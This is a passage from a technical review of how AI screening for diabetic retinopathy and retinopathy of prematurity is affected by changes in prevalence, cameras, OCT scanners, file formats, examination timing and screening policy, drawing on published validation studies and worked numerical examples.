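| Krogh and colleagues | Any retinopathy, by image | 5.7% | 73.7% | 90.2% | 31.1% |
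| Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, AEYE-1 | More than mild | 12.3% | 93.0% | 91.4% | 60.2% |
| *Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera* | Referable retinopathy | 13.5% | 17 of 17 cases | 57.8% | 27.0% |

The Danish figures come from *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026), which tested RetinaLyze at ten general practices. *Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera* used EyerMaps.

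Prevalence explains only part of the variation in PPV. Disease was slightly more common in the portable camera study than in AEYE-1, but the PPV was less than half as high because the software flagged 42% of the patients without referable disease. With AEYE-1's specificity, the portable camera study's PPV would have been about 64%.

The choice of patients affects the other columns. Vassallo and colleagues excluded people already diagnosed with retinopathy, which helps explain why they found no severe cases among 1,051 patients. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues also excluded anyone with a previous diagnosis. A clinic that screens such patients would probably see higher sensitivity and a higher PPV. Krogh and colleagues left out images on which their two graders disagreed about whether retinopathy was present. These were probably borderline cases, so the software might have done worse on the full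 set. On the other hand, two image-quality specialists judged 18.6% of the primary care images ungradable, while RetinaLyze rejected none of them. Removing those images raised its sensitivity from 73.7% to 80.0% but left the PPV at about 30%.

Measures that ignore prevalence make performance look much better. Ran, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Prospective Validation and Economic Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, combined 47 studies and found an AUC of 0.959 for referable disease. Even with an AUC that high, most flags can be false when few patients have the disease. Performance also varied with the region, clinical pathway and reference standard, among other factors.

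How much a low PPV matters depends on what happens after a flag. Kanagasingam and colleagues recommended that an ophthalmologist look at flagged images before anyone refers the patient. In Midland, the ophthalmologist would have checked 17 sets of photographs instead of 193. Some false alarms are also useful. DAIRET flagged 161 patients in Lombardy who had no retinopathy, but 35 of them had another finding, such as a membrane on the retina or signs of a past vein blockage, that might have justified a visit to a specialist.

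## Differences in cameras, scanners and image files

A clinic's software can give different results after the clinic buys a new camera, even if the patients, their diseases and the stages of those diseases stay the same. Most studies of this kind of acquisition shift compare different cameras in different groups of patients, although it should be easy to photograph the same eye with two cameras.

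### What changes with the equipment

*From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025), a review of diabetic screening research, lists sensors, optics, resolution, pupil dilation and field of view among the differences between collections of eye photographs.

A camera with a narrow field of view misses part of the retina. The RetCam, a camera for infants' eyes, captures 120 to 130 degrees at once, and the Phoenix ICON captures 100 (Derks, Tekin and colleagues, 2025, *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based model for retinopathy of prematurity screening*). If the disease lies outside the frame, the image looks healthy to any reader. When the label comes from a doctor who examined the whole retina, a narrower view also changes p(y|x), because more of the healthy-looking images come from diseased eyes. This is therefore not covariate shift, and importance weighting would underestimate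 the number of misses.

Resolution limits how small a lesion the software can detect. Before a network processes a photograph, a program usually shrinks it to a fixed grid of pixels. On a 45-degree photograph, each pixel covers a fifth of a degree of retina if the grid is 224 pixels wide, and about a twentieth if it is 952 pixels wide. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, compared four grid sizes on Brazilian photographs. With one simple classifier, the AUC for diabetic retinopathy rose from 0.893 at 224 pixels to 0.940 at 672 pixels, but did not rise further at 952 pixels.

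An image's colour and brightness depend on the sensor, the flash, the camera's settings and the eye itself. A brightness setting that suits a pale retina can underexpose a dark one, so the same camera may work well for one group of patients and badly for another. Derks and colleagues suspect that this happened at their hospital in Rotterdam, where some images were too dark to analyze and others too bright.

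Using a handheld camera without pupil-widening drops lowers the share of gradable images by about 20%, according to *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues, 2022). Results from handheld cameras may also depend more on the operator. In a sub-study of the AEYE-DS trials, Dvey-Aharon and colleagues had several novices photograph the same patients. The software's results agreed between operators 98% of the time with a tabletop camera and 95% with a handheld one. Each comparison included only about 20 patients, so the difference could be due to chance.

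### Shortcut learning

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 photographs from a hospital, where 80% of patients have retinopathy, and 1,000 from a screening van, where 10% do. The hospital uses camera A and the van uses camera B. A network that only recognized the camera could label every hospital picture diseased and every van picture healthy. It would be correct for 800 + 900 = 1,700 of the 2,000 pictures, or 85%. Internal testing on other photographs from the same two places would also give about 85%, so it would not reveal the problem. If the van then switched to camera A, the network would label every patient there diseased and be correct for only 10% of them.

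This is shortcut learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes it as a model using a correlation between the diagnosis and some other property of the image instead of using features relevant to the diagnosis.

A real network would probably combine the camera's marks with the lesions it detects. The odds of disease are 0.8/0.2 = 4 in the hospital and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 in the van, a 36-fold difference. If the photographs are otherwise alike within each diagnosis, a network that has learned the source data perfectly will give odds of disease 36 times as high for a picture with camera A's marks as for the same picture with camera B's. For a retina that looks equally typical of diseased and healthy eyes, it will give an 80% probability of disease with camera A and 10% with camera B. Both probabilities are correct on the source data, but they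 become wrong when camera A moves to the van, because its marks no longer indicate a hospital patient. The marks are part of the image x, so p(y|x) has changed, and even a perfect model of the source data will give wrong probabilities.

Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, showed, though not with eye images, that networks can learn to identify which camera took a picture and infer the label from that. These networks did not generalize well to images without the correlation between camera and label, or to images from unfamiliar cameras. They appeared to identify cameras by fine-grained patterns, which the cameras' built-in processing may add, rather than by overall colour or lens distortion. If retinal cameras leave similar patterns, matching the colours of two cameras would not remove them, and a person comparing the photographs might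 not notice them.

Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* that differences in camera type often confound large collections of fundus photographs. They built a model that generates artificial fundus images and separates the patient's characteristics from the camera's effects. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* mentions the edge of the camera's frame and rings of illumination as possible shortcuts.

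The direct way to break the link is to photograph the same patients with every camera, as *CauDR* (2023) suggests. Each camera would then have the same share of diseased patients, and the factor of 36 in the example above would fall to 1. Because this is a lot of work, *CauDR* proposes a method that simulates the change of camera instead. Such methods are hard to test because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in a real dataset. The 2026 benchmark avoids this problem by adding artificial acquisition noise to OCT scans as a known confounder for drusen.

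### Two desktop cameras in São Paulo

Tang's study used a public collection of photographs from three outpatient centres in São Paulo, with 8,524 patients, about 16% of whom had diabetes. A Canon CR-2 took about 65% of the pictures and a Nikon NF5050 took the rest. Tang started from a network that other researchers had already trained on retinal photographs, left its weights unchanged, and trained simple classifiers on its output using only Canon images. For each of 12 tasks, Tang chose the version that did best on Canon images and tested it on both cameras. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

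| Task | Measure | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy, yes or no | AUC | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Macular oedema | AUC | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | AUC | 0.976 | 0.909 |
| Haemorrhage | AUC | 0.804 | 0.569 |
| Stage of diabetic retinopathy | Agreement (1 is perfect) | 0.692 | 0.527 |

Changing the camera barely affected retinopathy detection, but haemorrhage detection fell nearly to the level of guessing. The haemorrhage figures are imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.67 to 0.89 for the Canon and 0.45 to 0.72 for the Nikon, so the true loss could be small.

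The loss in staging depends heavily on the classifier. The full staging results seem to contradict Tang's conclusion that the choice of classifier matters less than the camera. One of the five types of classifier, a support vector machine, did better on Nikon images than on Canon images at every grid size (for example, 0.716 against 0.662 at 672 pixels). A developer with only Canon images would have had no reason to choose it, because another classifier scored slightly higher on those images.

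The photographs also differed in quality. By the dataset's own criteria, 18.6% of Nikon images were inadequate, compared with 8.8% of Canon images, mostly because they did not show the right area of the retina. The difference could come from the camera, the staff who used it or the patients. Tang says the data cannot fully separate the camera's effect from that of image quality.

### Cameras for infants' eyes

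Chen, Coyner and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for the Diagnosis of Stage in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, used 5,943 RetCam images from nine North American institutions and 5,049 images from four hospitals in Nepal, which used an Indian camera called the 3nethra. They trained one network on each collection and one on both to detect whether an image showed stage 1, 2 or 3 disease. They then tested each single-collection network on images from the other population.

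| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | North America | 0.99 | 94% |
| North America | Nepal | 0.96 | 52% |
| Nepal | Nepal | 0.97 | 73% |
| Nepal | North America | 0.62 | 44% |

The two networks failed in different ways. The North American network missed nearly half of the diseased images from Nepal, but it still ranked diseased images above healthy ones almost every time (AUC 0.96). Its threshold had not been adjusted for the shift in its scores. If the scores of diseased and healthy images follow bell curves of equal width, a lower threshold would have given a sensitivity of about 88% at a specificity of 90%. No threshold would have made the Nepali network work well in North America, where its AUC was only 0.62.

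Training on both collections raised sensitivity to 98% in North America and 82% in Nepal. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to more varied training data, although the combined collection was also about twice as large. The study cannot separate the effect of the camera from that of the infants, because one camera took every North American image and the other took every Nepali image.

In *Development and international validation of custom-engineered and code-free deep-learning models*, Wagner, Liefers and colleagues (2023) come closer to separating the effects of camera and population. They trained two models to tell healthy images from those with plus disease or its milder form, pre-plus, using RetCam images of 1,370 newborns in London. They then tested the models on 338 images from the United States, Brazil and Egypt. On RetCam images from abroad, the AUC ranged from 0.969 to 1.000,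 as good as in London. On images from another camera, the 3nethra neo, it fell to 0.891 for one model and 0.865 for the other.

The new camera is the most likely cause of the drop, since the models handled images of new populations taken with the camera used in training. But the sample was small, and the plausible ranges for the 3nethra neo extend to about 0.97, so chance could account for much of the difference. The performance of the i-ROP system, also trained on RetCam images, seems to have dropped less. Derks and colleagues cite earlier work in which its sensitivity for type 1 disease, the kind that needs treatment, was 100% on American RetCam images and 97.3% on Indian 3nethra images.

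Derks and colleagues tested the i-ROP system on the Phoenix ICON. Their study included 66 of 78 eligible infants born in 2021, with about 4,410 images from 213 screening examinations. The system first checks each image, mainly for a visible optic disc, and only 1,223 images (28%) passed. The rest were too dark, too bright or blurred, or showed only the outer retina. This was partly because the developers had trained the system on five standard views of each eye, a protocol the Rotterdam hospital did not follow. A smaller field of view also makes it harder to include the optic disc in a picture of the outer retina.

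Out of 419 examinations of single eyes, 60 had no usable image. The study counted these as referrals to an ophthalmologist. It did the same for any infant with no usable image of one or both eyes, or with only one eye examined, which happened in 51 of the 213 examinations. The results per infant examination were:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 disease | 100% | 72.4% |
| More-than-mild disease | 82.0% | 77.0% |

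Derks and colleagues conclude that the system works about as well with the Phoenix ICON as with the RetCam. With the ICON, its sensitivity for more-than-mild disease is close to the 83.5% and 80.8% per examination that it achieved in the United States and India. But the published rates imply that it referred infants at 108 examinations, and 51 of those referrals came from the rule about missing images. In four of the 51, the infant had type 1 disease and was referred by that rule alone. One infant whom doctors treated before type 1 disease developed was also referred only because of poor images.

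The detection rate for type 1 disease is less certain than the plausible range that Derks and colleagues give, 94.7% to 100%. That range fits a calculation with 68 positive examinations, but they recorded type 1 disease in only 29 examinations of single eyes, so the 68 apparently include later examinations of infants whom the system had already referred. Doctors treated 12 infants, one of them without type 1 disease. If the other 11 are all the infants who had it, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. The study also used a lower referral threshold than the earlier work (2.9 instead of 3.1 on the system's nine-point scale), which makes it easier to catch every case. Derks and colleagues suggest that each camera may need its own threshold.

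### Tabletop, handheld and low-cost cameras

The AEYE-DS trials are the best evidence that diabetic screening software can work with a different type of camera. AEYE-1 used a Topcon NW400, a tabletop model. For AEYE-2, staff photographed 317 of the same patients with a handheld Optomed Aurora. AEYE-3 used the handheld camera on 362 new patients. Plausible ranges are in brackets:

| Trial | Camera | Sensitivity | Specificity |
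|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Tabletop | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) |

The two handheld trials differ by 5 points in specificity, more than either differs from the tabletop trial. Both used the same software and type of camera, so the gap must come from the patients, the operators or chance. Any effect on specificity of switching from tabletop to handheld is too small to distinguish from this variation. But the handheld trials had few patients with the disease, so a loss of several points in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

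AEYE-2 comes close to the ideal comparison because its patients were photographed with both cameras. The number of patients whose results differed between cameras would directly measure the effect of changing camera, but Dvey-Aharon and colleagues give only separate totals for each one. The maker of AEYE-DS also designed the software to work with different cameras. The trials allowed retakes and eye drops, which made good pictures more likely, and about one patient in ten had drops. The trials therefore tested a handheld camera together with a careful protocol. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, most of whom work for the maker, cite a lower sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 82% for a rival system with a handheld RetinaVue 700.

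In 2025, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues reported much worse results from northern India in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*. They tested three commercial algorithms on 250 people with diabetes at a public health centre and a hospital clinic. An optometrist photographed the patients' retinas with a low-cost portable camera, the 3Netra Classic. Patients sat in a dark room for at least two minutes beforehand to widen their pupils without drops.

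According to the study's abstract, sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80% and specificity from 14% to 96%. The 80% figure seems to be an error, since the full text gives 97.7%, which fits the counts. One algorithm flagged 446 of the 500 eyes, although only 133 had retinopathy, so it caught nearly every case but cleared only 14% of the healthy eyes. The best algorithm overall had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%. An FDA-approved product also entered the study but dropped out after an interim analysis found that its specificity was low.

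It is tempting to blame the cheap camera for the difference from AEYE-DS, but the studies differ in almost everything else:

| | AEYE-DS trials | Indian clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One product | Three other products |
| Pupil-widening drops | If three attempts failed | None |
| Disease to detect | More than mild | Any retinopathy |
| Reference standard | Three readers with wide-field photographs and OCT | One ophthalmologist with the same photographs as the software |
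| Unit | Patient | Eye |

The definition of disease alone could explain much of the gap in sensitivity. The software in the Lombardy study, for example, detected only 53% of mild cases. The camera cannot explain why specificity differed among the three algorithms in India, because they all read the same photographs. The camera might have made all three perform worse, but measuring that effect would require photographs of the same patients taken with a better camera.

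Duggal and colleagues then installed the best algorithm at another health centre and tested it on 343 patients. Its maker had since retrained it to grade severity and detect macular oedema. The researchers report that its sensitivity for retinopathy rose to 99.6% while its specificity fell to 64.7%. These figures appear to be swapped. The software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and human graders found it in 189, so the software cannot have caught nearly all the cases. If the figures are swapped, sensitivity was 64.7%, slightly lower than before, and specificity was 99.6%.

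Nunez do Rio and colleagues tested an algorithm that had been developed on photographs taken through dilated pupils. Field workers with little training went from house to house at 20 sites across India and photographed 11,199 people with a handheld camera, without dilating their pupils. The algorithm identified 63% of the eyes with referable disease, and only 30% of the eyes it classified as referable had referable disease. The comparison with human graders was also uneven, because the graders assessed every photograph of an eye while the software processed only those centred on the macula. Performance varied between sites using the same model of camera, which suggests that local conditions and the people taking the pictures had a large effect.

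### When the software rejects the image

A shift in image quality may not lower accuracy if the software refuses to read the worst images. Google's system for diabetic retinopathy refused some images in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. They describe a tension between the image quality the model required and what clinics with limited resources could produce.

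Google had trained its medical AI system on high-quality images and designed it to reject images below a set standard, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients without a result had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought these visits were unnecessary because they could see no disease in the rejected images, and they spent time trying to retake or edit the images.

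The system's accuracy of over 90% in the laboratory did not indicate how many patients would go home without a result. In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy, but 31.5% of the 7,651 patients needed a referral because of retinopathy, macular oedema, poor eyesight or ungradable images.

A study that leaves out ungradable images can make software look much better than it is for the clinic as a whole. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, 100 of them with referable disease. The software rejects the images of 200 people, 30 of whom have the disease. Among the other 800, it catches 63 of 70 cases and clears 657 of 730 healthy people. Its accuracy depends on what happens to the 200:

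| Ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 63 of 70 (90%) | 657 of 730 (90%) |
| All referred to a specialist | 93 of 100 (93%) | 657 of 900 (73%) |
| Sent home without follow-up | 63 of 100 (63%) | 827 of 900 (92%) |

The usual way of reporting gives the top row. Derks and colleagues used the second method, which is fairer, though it credits the software with cases it never assessed. The third row shows the result if patients miss their follow-up appointments, as many do. At the Indian health centre where Duggal and colleagues installed the software, only 9 of 64 referred patients are known to have seen an ophthalmologist as advised.

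Leaving out poor images also removes those the software would be most likely to misread if it had to give an answer. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ways carefully selected test data inflate performance. Readers cannot always tell whether a study has left such images out. Duggal and colleagues write that they included ungradable images in their first test, but the published percentages fit the 484 eyes that the human grader could assess, not all 500. Because so few eyes were ungradable, this made little difference to their results.

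The software that checks image quality can also fail on a new camera or a new group of patients. At the same Indian health centre, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts, but the algorithm rejected only four of the 50. It gave the other 46 a result that the graders could not check from the photograph. In Nunez do Rio and colleagues' survey, the software graded 35% of the eyes that people found ungradable and rejected 9% of those that people could grade. A low rejection rate may therefore mean either that the images are good or that the software accepts too many poor ones.

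Better imaging conditions can sometimes reverse this kind of shift without any change to the software. Duggal and colleagues say that bad lighting and power problems had made 26% of images ungradable. Dark rooms, more reliable equipment and other adjustments raised the share of images that people could grade to 95.6%.

### OCT scanners

The appearance of an OCT scan depends on the scanner's design as well as on the eye. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, found that this could severely reduce the accuracy of a system that had matched experts. DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built the system from two networks. The first labels each part of the scan as a type of tissue, fluid or artefact, and the second uses the resulting map to choose one of four referral options, from urgent to observation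 only.

The team trained both networks on scans from Topcon machines. The system's referral was wrong for 5.5% of 997 new Topcon patients. It was wrong for 46.6% of 116 patients scanned on a Spectralis, made by Heidelberg Engineering, because the tissue network had labelled the unfamiliar appearance as additional layers of the retina.

The team retrained only the tissue network, adding 152 Spectralis scans with the tissues marked by hand. The error rate on the same 116 patients fell to 3.4%, or 4 patients. This is unusually strong evidence that the scanner caused the earlier errors. The patients were different from those in the Topcon test, but they cannot have been much harder to diagnose, since the system got nearly all of them right once it could read their scans. The network that chose the referral was unchanged, so what it had learned about disease still applied.

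The size of the loss depended on the scanner. On 61 scans from a third machine, the Zeiss Cirrus, the original system had an error rate of 16.4%. De Fauw and colleagues had picked the Spectralis for the main test partly because its scans looked so different from Topcon's, so the 46.6% error rate on that machine may be close to the worst case. Moorfields was using 28 Topcon scanners and 9 Spectralis at the time, so the original system could have worked on some of the hospital's scanners and failed on others.

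Ong and colleagues describe a similar failure. They wanted to use a model that marks retinal layers and signs of disease. Its developers had trained it almost a decade earlier on scans from one manufacturer's device. The model did worse on other devices, and it marked the tissues wrongly on a scan from an older machine until the team retrained it. They show examples but do not give an error rate.

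### One scan in three file formats

The same scan can give different results depending on how it is exported. Most OCT manufacturers store scans in their own formats, such as Topcon's .fda, Heidelberg's .e2e and Zeiss's .img, and researchers often have to work out for themselves how to read them. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, is common in radiology, but ophthalmic manufacturers have adopted it less consistently.

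Ong and colleagues exported a single scan in three ways and ran the same tissue-marking model on each version. The pictures differed only slightly, pixel by pixel:

| File | Result |
|---|---|
| .sdb | Correct |
| .e2e, read with a conversion program | The retina had gaps in it |
| DICOM | The model missed the back surface of the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye |

The surface of the vitreous was hard to see in the DICOM image itself, so the export had removed information that the model needed. The eye, the scanner and the moment of scanning were identical, so only the export could have caused the differences. But this is one scan, and Ong and colleagues do not say how many others would be affected or whether such errors would change a diagnosis.

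Hospitals can cause this kind of shift without buying new equipment. Ong and colleagues report that upgrading Heidelberg's image-management software, Heyex, from version 1 to version 2 led to DICOM files with different resolution and tissue markings. An IT department might install such an upgrade without telling the eye clinic, and the clinic would have no reason to suspect a problem with its AI software, since the patients and scanners would be the same. A hospital could test for the problem by exporting the same few dozen stored scans before and after an upgrade and running the AI on both sets. Nobody would need to diagnose the patients again, because any change in the results would have to come from the files.

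## Changes in examination timing, clinical practice and health policy

If a hospital changes when it examines patients or whom it invites, the images it collects can change even though its cameras and file formats stay the same. Doctors, managers and governments usually make these decisions for reasons unrelated to AI. Timing matters most in retinopathy of prematurity, where an eye can go from healthy to diseased and back within weeks.

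### Infants' age at the examination

At a postmenstrual age of 31 or 32 weeks, the outer retina usually has no vessels yet and few infants have severe disease. More infants develop disease over the following weeks, and the milder stages usually clear up without treatment. A hospital that examines infants a month later therefore photographs retinas that are more mature and finds a different prevalence of disease, even among the same infants.

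Let a be an infant's postmenstrual age at the examination. Then

p(x,y) = Σ p(x,y|a) p(a), summed over the ages.

The screening schedule determines p(a), the distribution of age at examination. If nothing else changes, a new schedule causes a subgroup shift in which each age is a subgroup. This is also covariate shift if the label is plus disease judged only from the photograph. It may not be covariate shift for models that predict whether an infant will need treatment later, because the same photograph can indicate a different risk at different ages.

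Suppose that slightly widened vessels lead to treatment in 20% of infants who have them at 33 weeks, but in only 4% of those who have them at 40 weeks, when most of the danger has passed. If 80% of the photographs with such vessels come from the earlier age, the chance of treatment given this image is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% = 16.8%.

If later examinations reverse the proportions, the risk falls to 7.2%. A model that does not receive the infant's age would then overestimate the risk more than twofold. Giving the model the age as well as the image would solve this problem.

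Postmenstrual age alone may not be enough to show whether an examination falls before or after an infant's peak risk. In *Individual Risk Prediction for Sight-Threatening Retinopathy of Prematurity Using Birth Characteristics*, Pivodic, Hård and colleagues studied 6,947 infants born at 24 to 30 weeks. The risk of needing treatment peaked about 12 weeks after birth, however early the infant was born. That is a postmenstrual age of about 36 weeks for an infant born at 24 weeks and about 42 weeks for one born at 30. An examination at 37 weeks would therefore come after the peak for the first infant and well before it for the second.

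*Single-Examination Risk Prediction of Severe Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2021) avoids variation in examination timing by using photographs taken at 32 to 33 weeks' postmenstrual age. Its model combines gestational age at birth with a vascular severity score that software computes from the photographs. A 2022 study led by Aaron Coyner adapted the model for Asian programmes (Shaw, *Using AI to Screen for ROP in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, 2022). The adapted model used the same two inputs, but with photographs from each infant's first examination after 30 weeks (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2022). The infants' median postmenstrual age was 37 weeks, about a month more than in North America.

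| Infants | Sensitivity | Specificity | Warning before diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, two test sets | 100% | 48.9% and 80.8% | More than a month on average |
| India | 100% | 63% | Median 2 weeks (0 to 11) |
| Nepal | 100% | 77.8% | Median half a week (0 to 2) |
| Mongolia | 100% | 45.8% | Median 0 weeks (0 to 5) |

In Mongolia, the model gave no advance warning for at least half of the infants who needed treatment. In those infants, it detected disease that doctors could already diagnose, which is easier than predicting it.

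Later examinations should shorten the warning time, but none of these studies isolates the effect of timing, because the researchers retrained the model on Indian infants and neonatal care also differs between these countries. Screening programmes already have series of photographs of the same infants, so a direct test could run one unchanged model on those taken at 32, 34 and 36 weeks.

The age at examination can also depend on how ill the infant is. Lawanaskol, Patumanond and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Retinopathy of Prematurity in Thailand*, used the records of 681 infants, without images, to model the risk that the first eye examination will find any retinopathy. Doctors at the two hospitals requested that examination once they considered the infant stable, so very ill infants may have waited longer. The researchers could not check this because the hospitals had not systematically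 recorded the infants' ages at the examination.

The model's inputs include the number of days on oxygen, which reflects both illness and the wait for an examination. Each day multiplies the predicted odds of disease by e^0.027. If the examination is delayed by two weeks for an infant on oxygen but not on a ventilator, the odds rise by a factor of e^(14 × 0.027), or 1.46. A predicted risk of 1.1% becomes 1.6%, above the study's 1.5% cutoff for higher risk. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the plausible range for the oxygen coefficient includes zero. But a hospital that started to examine infants sooner would probably get lower scores for equally sick infants.

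One hospital also changed its policy for consulting ophthalmologists after supplying 637 of the infants, all from 2011 to 2015. Lawanaskol and colleagues say the model's calibration may drift and recommend that future models make their predictions at a fixed point in an infant's care. Foote, Ou and colleagues (2026) did this with clinical records of 103,701 American infants, building separate models for every second week from day 14 to day 98 after birth.

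Doctors increasingly treat severe retinopathy of prematurity by injecting drugs that block the growth of new vessels. Because the disease can return, treated patients need long follow-up, which Chiang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of retinopathy of prematurity regression*, describe as one of the biggest challenges of using these drugs. A programme that adopts them will therefore photograph patients at later ages and see more eyes in which treated disease is fading or returning, and a model trained only on untreated eyes has no examples of these.

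### England's move to two-yearly screening

From 2003, the UK's diabetic screening programmes offered everyone over 12 with diabetes a yearly appointment. Since October 2023, people in England with no retinopathy at two consecutive screenings have been invited every two years. They go back to yearly appointments if a later screening finds even mild retinopathy. New patients also start on yearly appointments. North East London invites them within three months of learning of their diagnosis, according to *Ethnic disparities in progression rates for sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy*.

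Pitt, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025), in *A simple score-based strategy to improve equity*, simulated the new rule with North East London's records from 2012 to 2023. For 105,083 people with two clear screenings, they hid the appointments that the new rule would have cancelled. Appointments fell by 54%, from 432,312 to 199,776. Of 3,694 diagnoses of sight-threatening retinopathy (here the same as referable disease), 1,444 (39%) would have been delayed.

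In the simulation, the reported share of appointments with such a diagnosis rose from 0.9% to 1.1%, but the 1.1% includes only the 2,250 on-time diagnoses. If the other 1,444 people still had the disease at their next appointment, the share would be about 1.8%, roughly double the old figure, as one would expect when disease has two years to develop instead of one.

A simplified programme shows how the rule changes each year's patients. Suppose it has 10,000 people, half of them low-risk, and that 20% of the other half have referable disease at each yearly screening:

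| | People screened | Referable disease | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10,000 | 1,043 | 10.4% |
| First year under the new rule | 10,000 | 1,043 | 10.4% |
| Second year | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Third year | 10,000 | 1,090 | 10.9% |
| Later, with low-risk patients spread evenly | 7,500 | 1,045 | 13.9% |

Everyone still attends in the first year because their last invitation came under the old rule. Low-risk patients are not invited in the second year and return together in the third. These swings would be smaller if the programme staggered its invitations, and they would fade as patients moved between the two groups. A manager who compared the second year with the third could easily mistake the change in who was invited for a rapid fall in retinopathy.

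If the labels are grades read from the photographs, this is covariate shift, because only the mix of photographs changes. It is not pure prevalence shift, because the mix of patients without referable disease also changes. People with mild retinopathy still come every year, while many of those with healthy eyes don't. If 2,000 people in the programme have mild retinopathy, their share of the patients without referable disease rises from 22% to 31% once the low-risk patients' visits are spread evenly across years. If DAIRET flagged healthy and mildly affected patients at the same rates as in Lombardy, its specificity would fall from 74% to 71%.

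A rule that screens people with clear histories half as often changes p(y|x) when the labels come from OCT, so covariate shift is the wrong description. The rule selects patients by their past grades, which contain information that the current photograph may lack. For example, two people may have identical yellow deposits in their photographs, but one has had retinopathy for years and the other has had two clear screenings. The first is probably more likely to have macular oedema. Screening people like the second less often therefore raises the average chance of oedema among screened patients with such photographs. A developer could prevent the change in p(y|x) by giving the model the earlier grades.

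Later diagnosis also means that some disease will be more advanced when the programme finds it. Severe cases are easier to detect, so the software's sensitivity could look better even though patients are worse off. The effect on overall sensitivity would be tiny, because low-risk patients account for only 45 of the 1,045 cases in the example.

### Who waits longer for a diagnosis

Earlier research supported longer screening intervals. *Screening Intervals for Diabetic Retinopathy and Implications for Care* cites a study of type 2 diabetes in which 0.3% of people without retinopathy developed sight-threatening disease in the first year. In an Icelandic study of 296 people screened every two years, everyone who developed macular oedema or proliferative retinopathy had already returned to yearly appointments because of milder disease. Pitt and colleagues object that such research mainly included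 White patients.

Their own simulation covers a much more diverse population. The table compares each group's chance of a sight-threatening diagnosis per appointment with that of White patients aged 41 or over who had had diabetes for less than ten years:

| Group | Yearly | Two-yearly | Points system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 41 or over, under 10 years of diabetes | 2.29 | 2.27 | 1.76 |
| South Asian, 41 or over, under 10 years | 1.65 | 1.61 | 1.58 |
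| White, 41 or over, 10 years or more | 1.61 | 1.58 | 1.13 |
| Black, 41 or over, 10 years or more | 3.44 | 3.28 | 1.57 |
| South Asian, 41 or over, 10 years or more | 3.33 | 3.12 | 2.16 |
| White, 40 or under | 2.54 | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Black, 40 or under | 4.09 | 4.10 | 2.30 |
| South Asian, 40 or under | 2.05 | 2.05 | 1.63 |

The ratios barely differ between yearly and two-yearly screening, so the new rule did not create the inequality, but it gives people with very different risks the same longer interval between screenings. If one group develops disease at 0.4% a year and another at 1%, the difference is 0.6 percentage points after one year and about 1.2 after two. The stable ratios also suggest that the new rule delays a similar share of diagnoses in every group, so a group with twice the risk would have about twice as many delayed diagnoses per person.

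The last column shows a points system that Pitt and colleagues propose, based on age, ethnicity and years with diabetes. People with four or more points would keep their yearly appointments. Late diagnoses would fall from 39% to 25%, and the programme would still save 43% of appointments. In South East London, the system reduced late diagnoses from 34% to 22%. Blood sugar and blood pressure were not an adequate substitute for ethnicity in the team's models. The team assumed in the simulation that people would keep attending as before, but some may lose the habit when appointments are two years apart.

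This fairer policy would cause a different subgroup shift, with more Black patients and more people with long-standing diabetes photographed each year than under the current rule. EyeArt flagged Black patients without referable disease more often than White patients without it, so the policy could raise the false positive rate of a programme that uses EyeArt.

### Several changes at Moorfields

Several changes can overlap in a hospital. *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation* (Ong, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1.3 million OCT scans of the macula from 85,444 adults who first attended Moorfields' retina clinics between February 2017 and July 2025. The collection's main purpose is to test the referral system that DeepMind and Moorfields developed. The datasheet describes what changed at the hospital but reports no accuracy figures for that system.

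Moorfields replaced older Topcon scanners with models that show finer detail and a wider area. Software upgrades altered the scan settings, the file formats and the automatic marking of retinal layers. From 2020, Topcon scans fell sharply and scans from Heidelberg's Spectralis rose. Over the whole period, the Spectralis produced 51% of the macular scans.

If the original DeepMind system's error rates for the two makes (5.5% for Topcon and 46.6% for the Spectralis) applied to the whole collection, its overall error rate would have been

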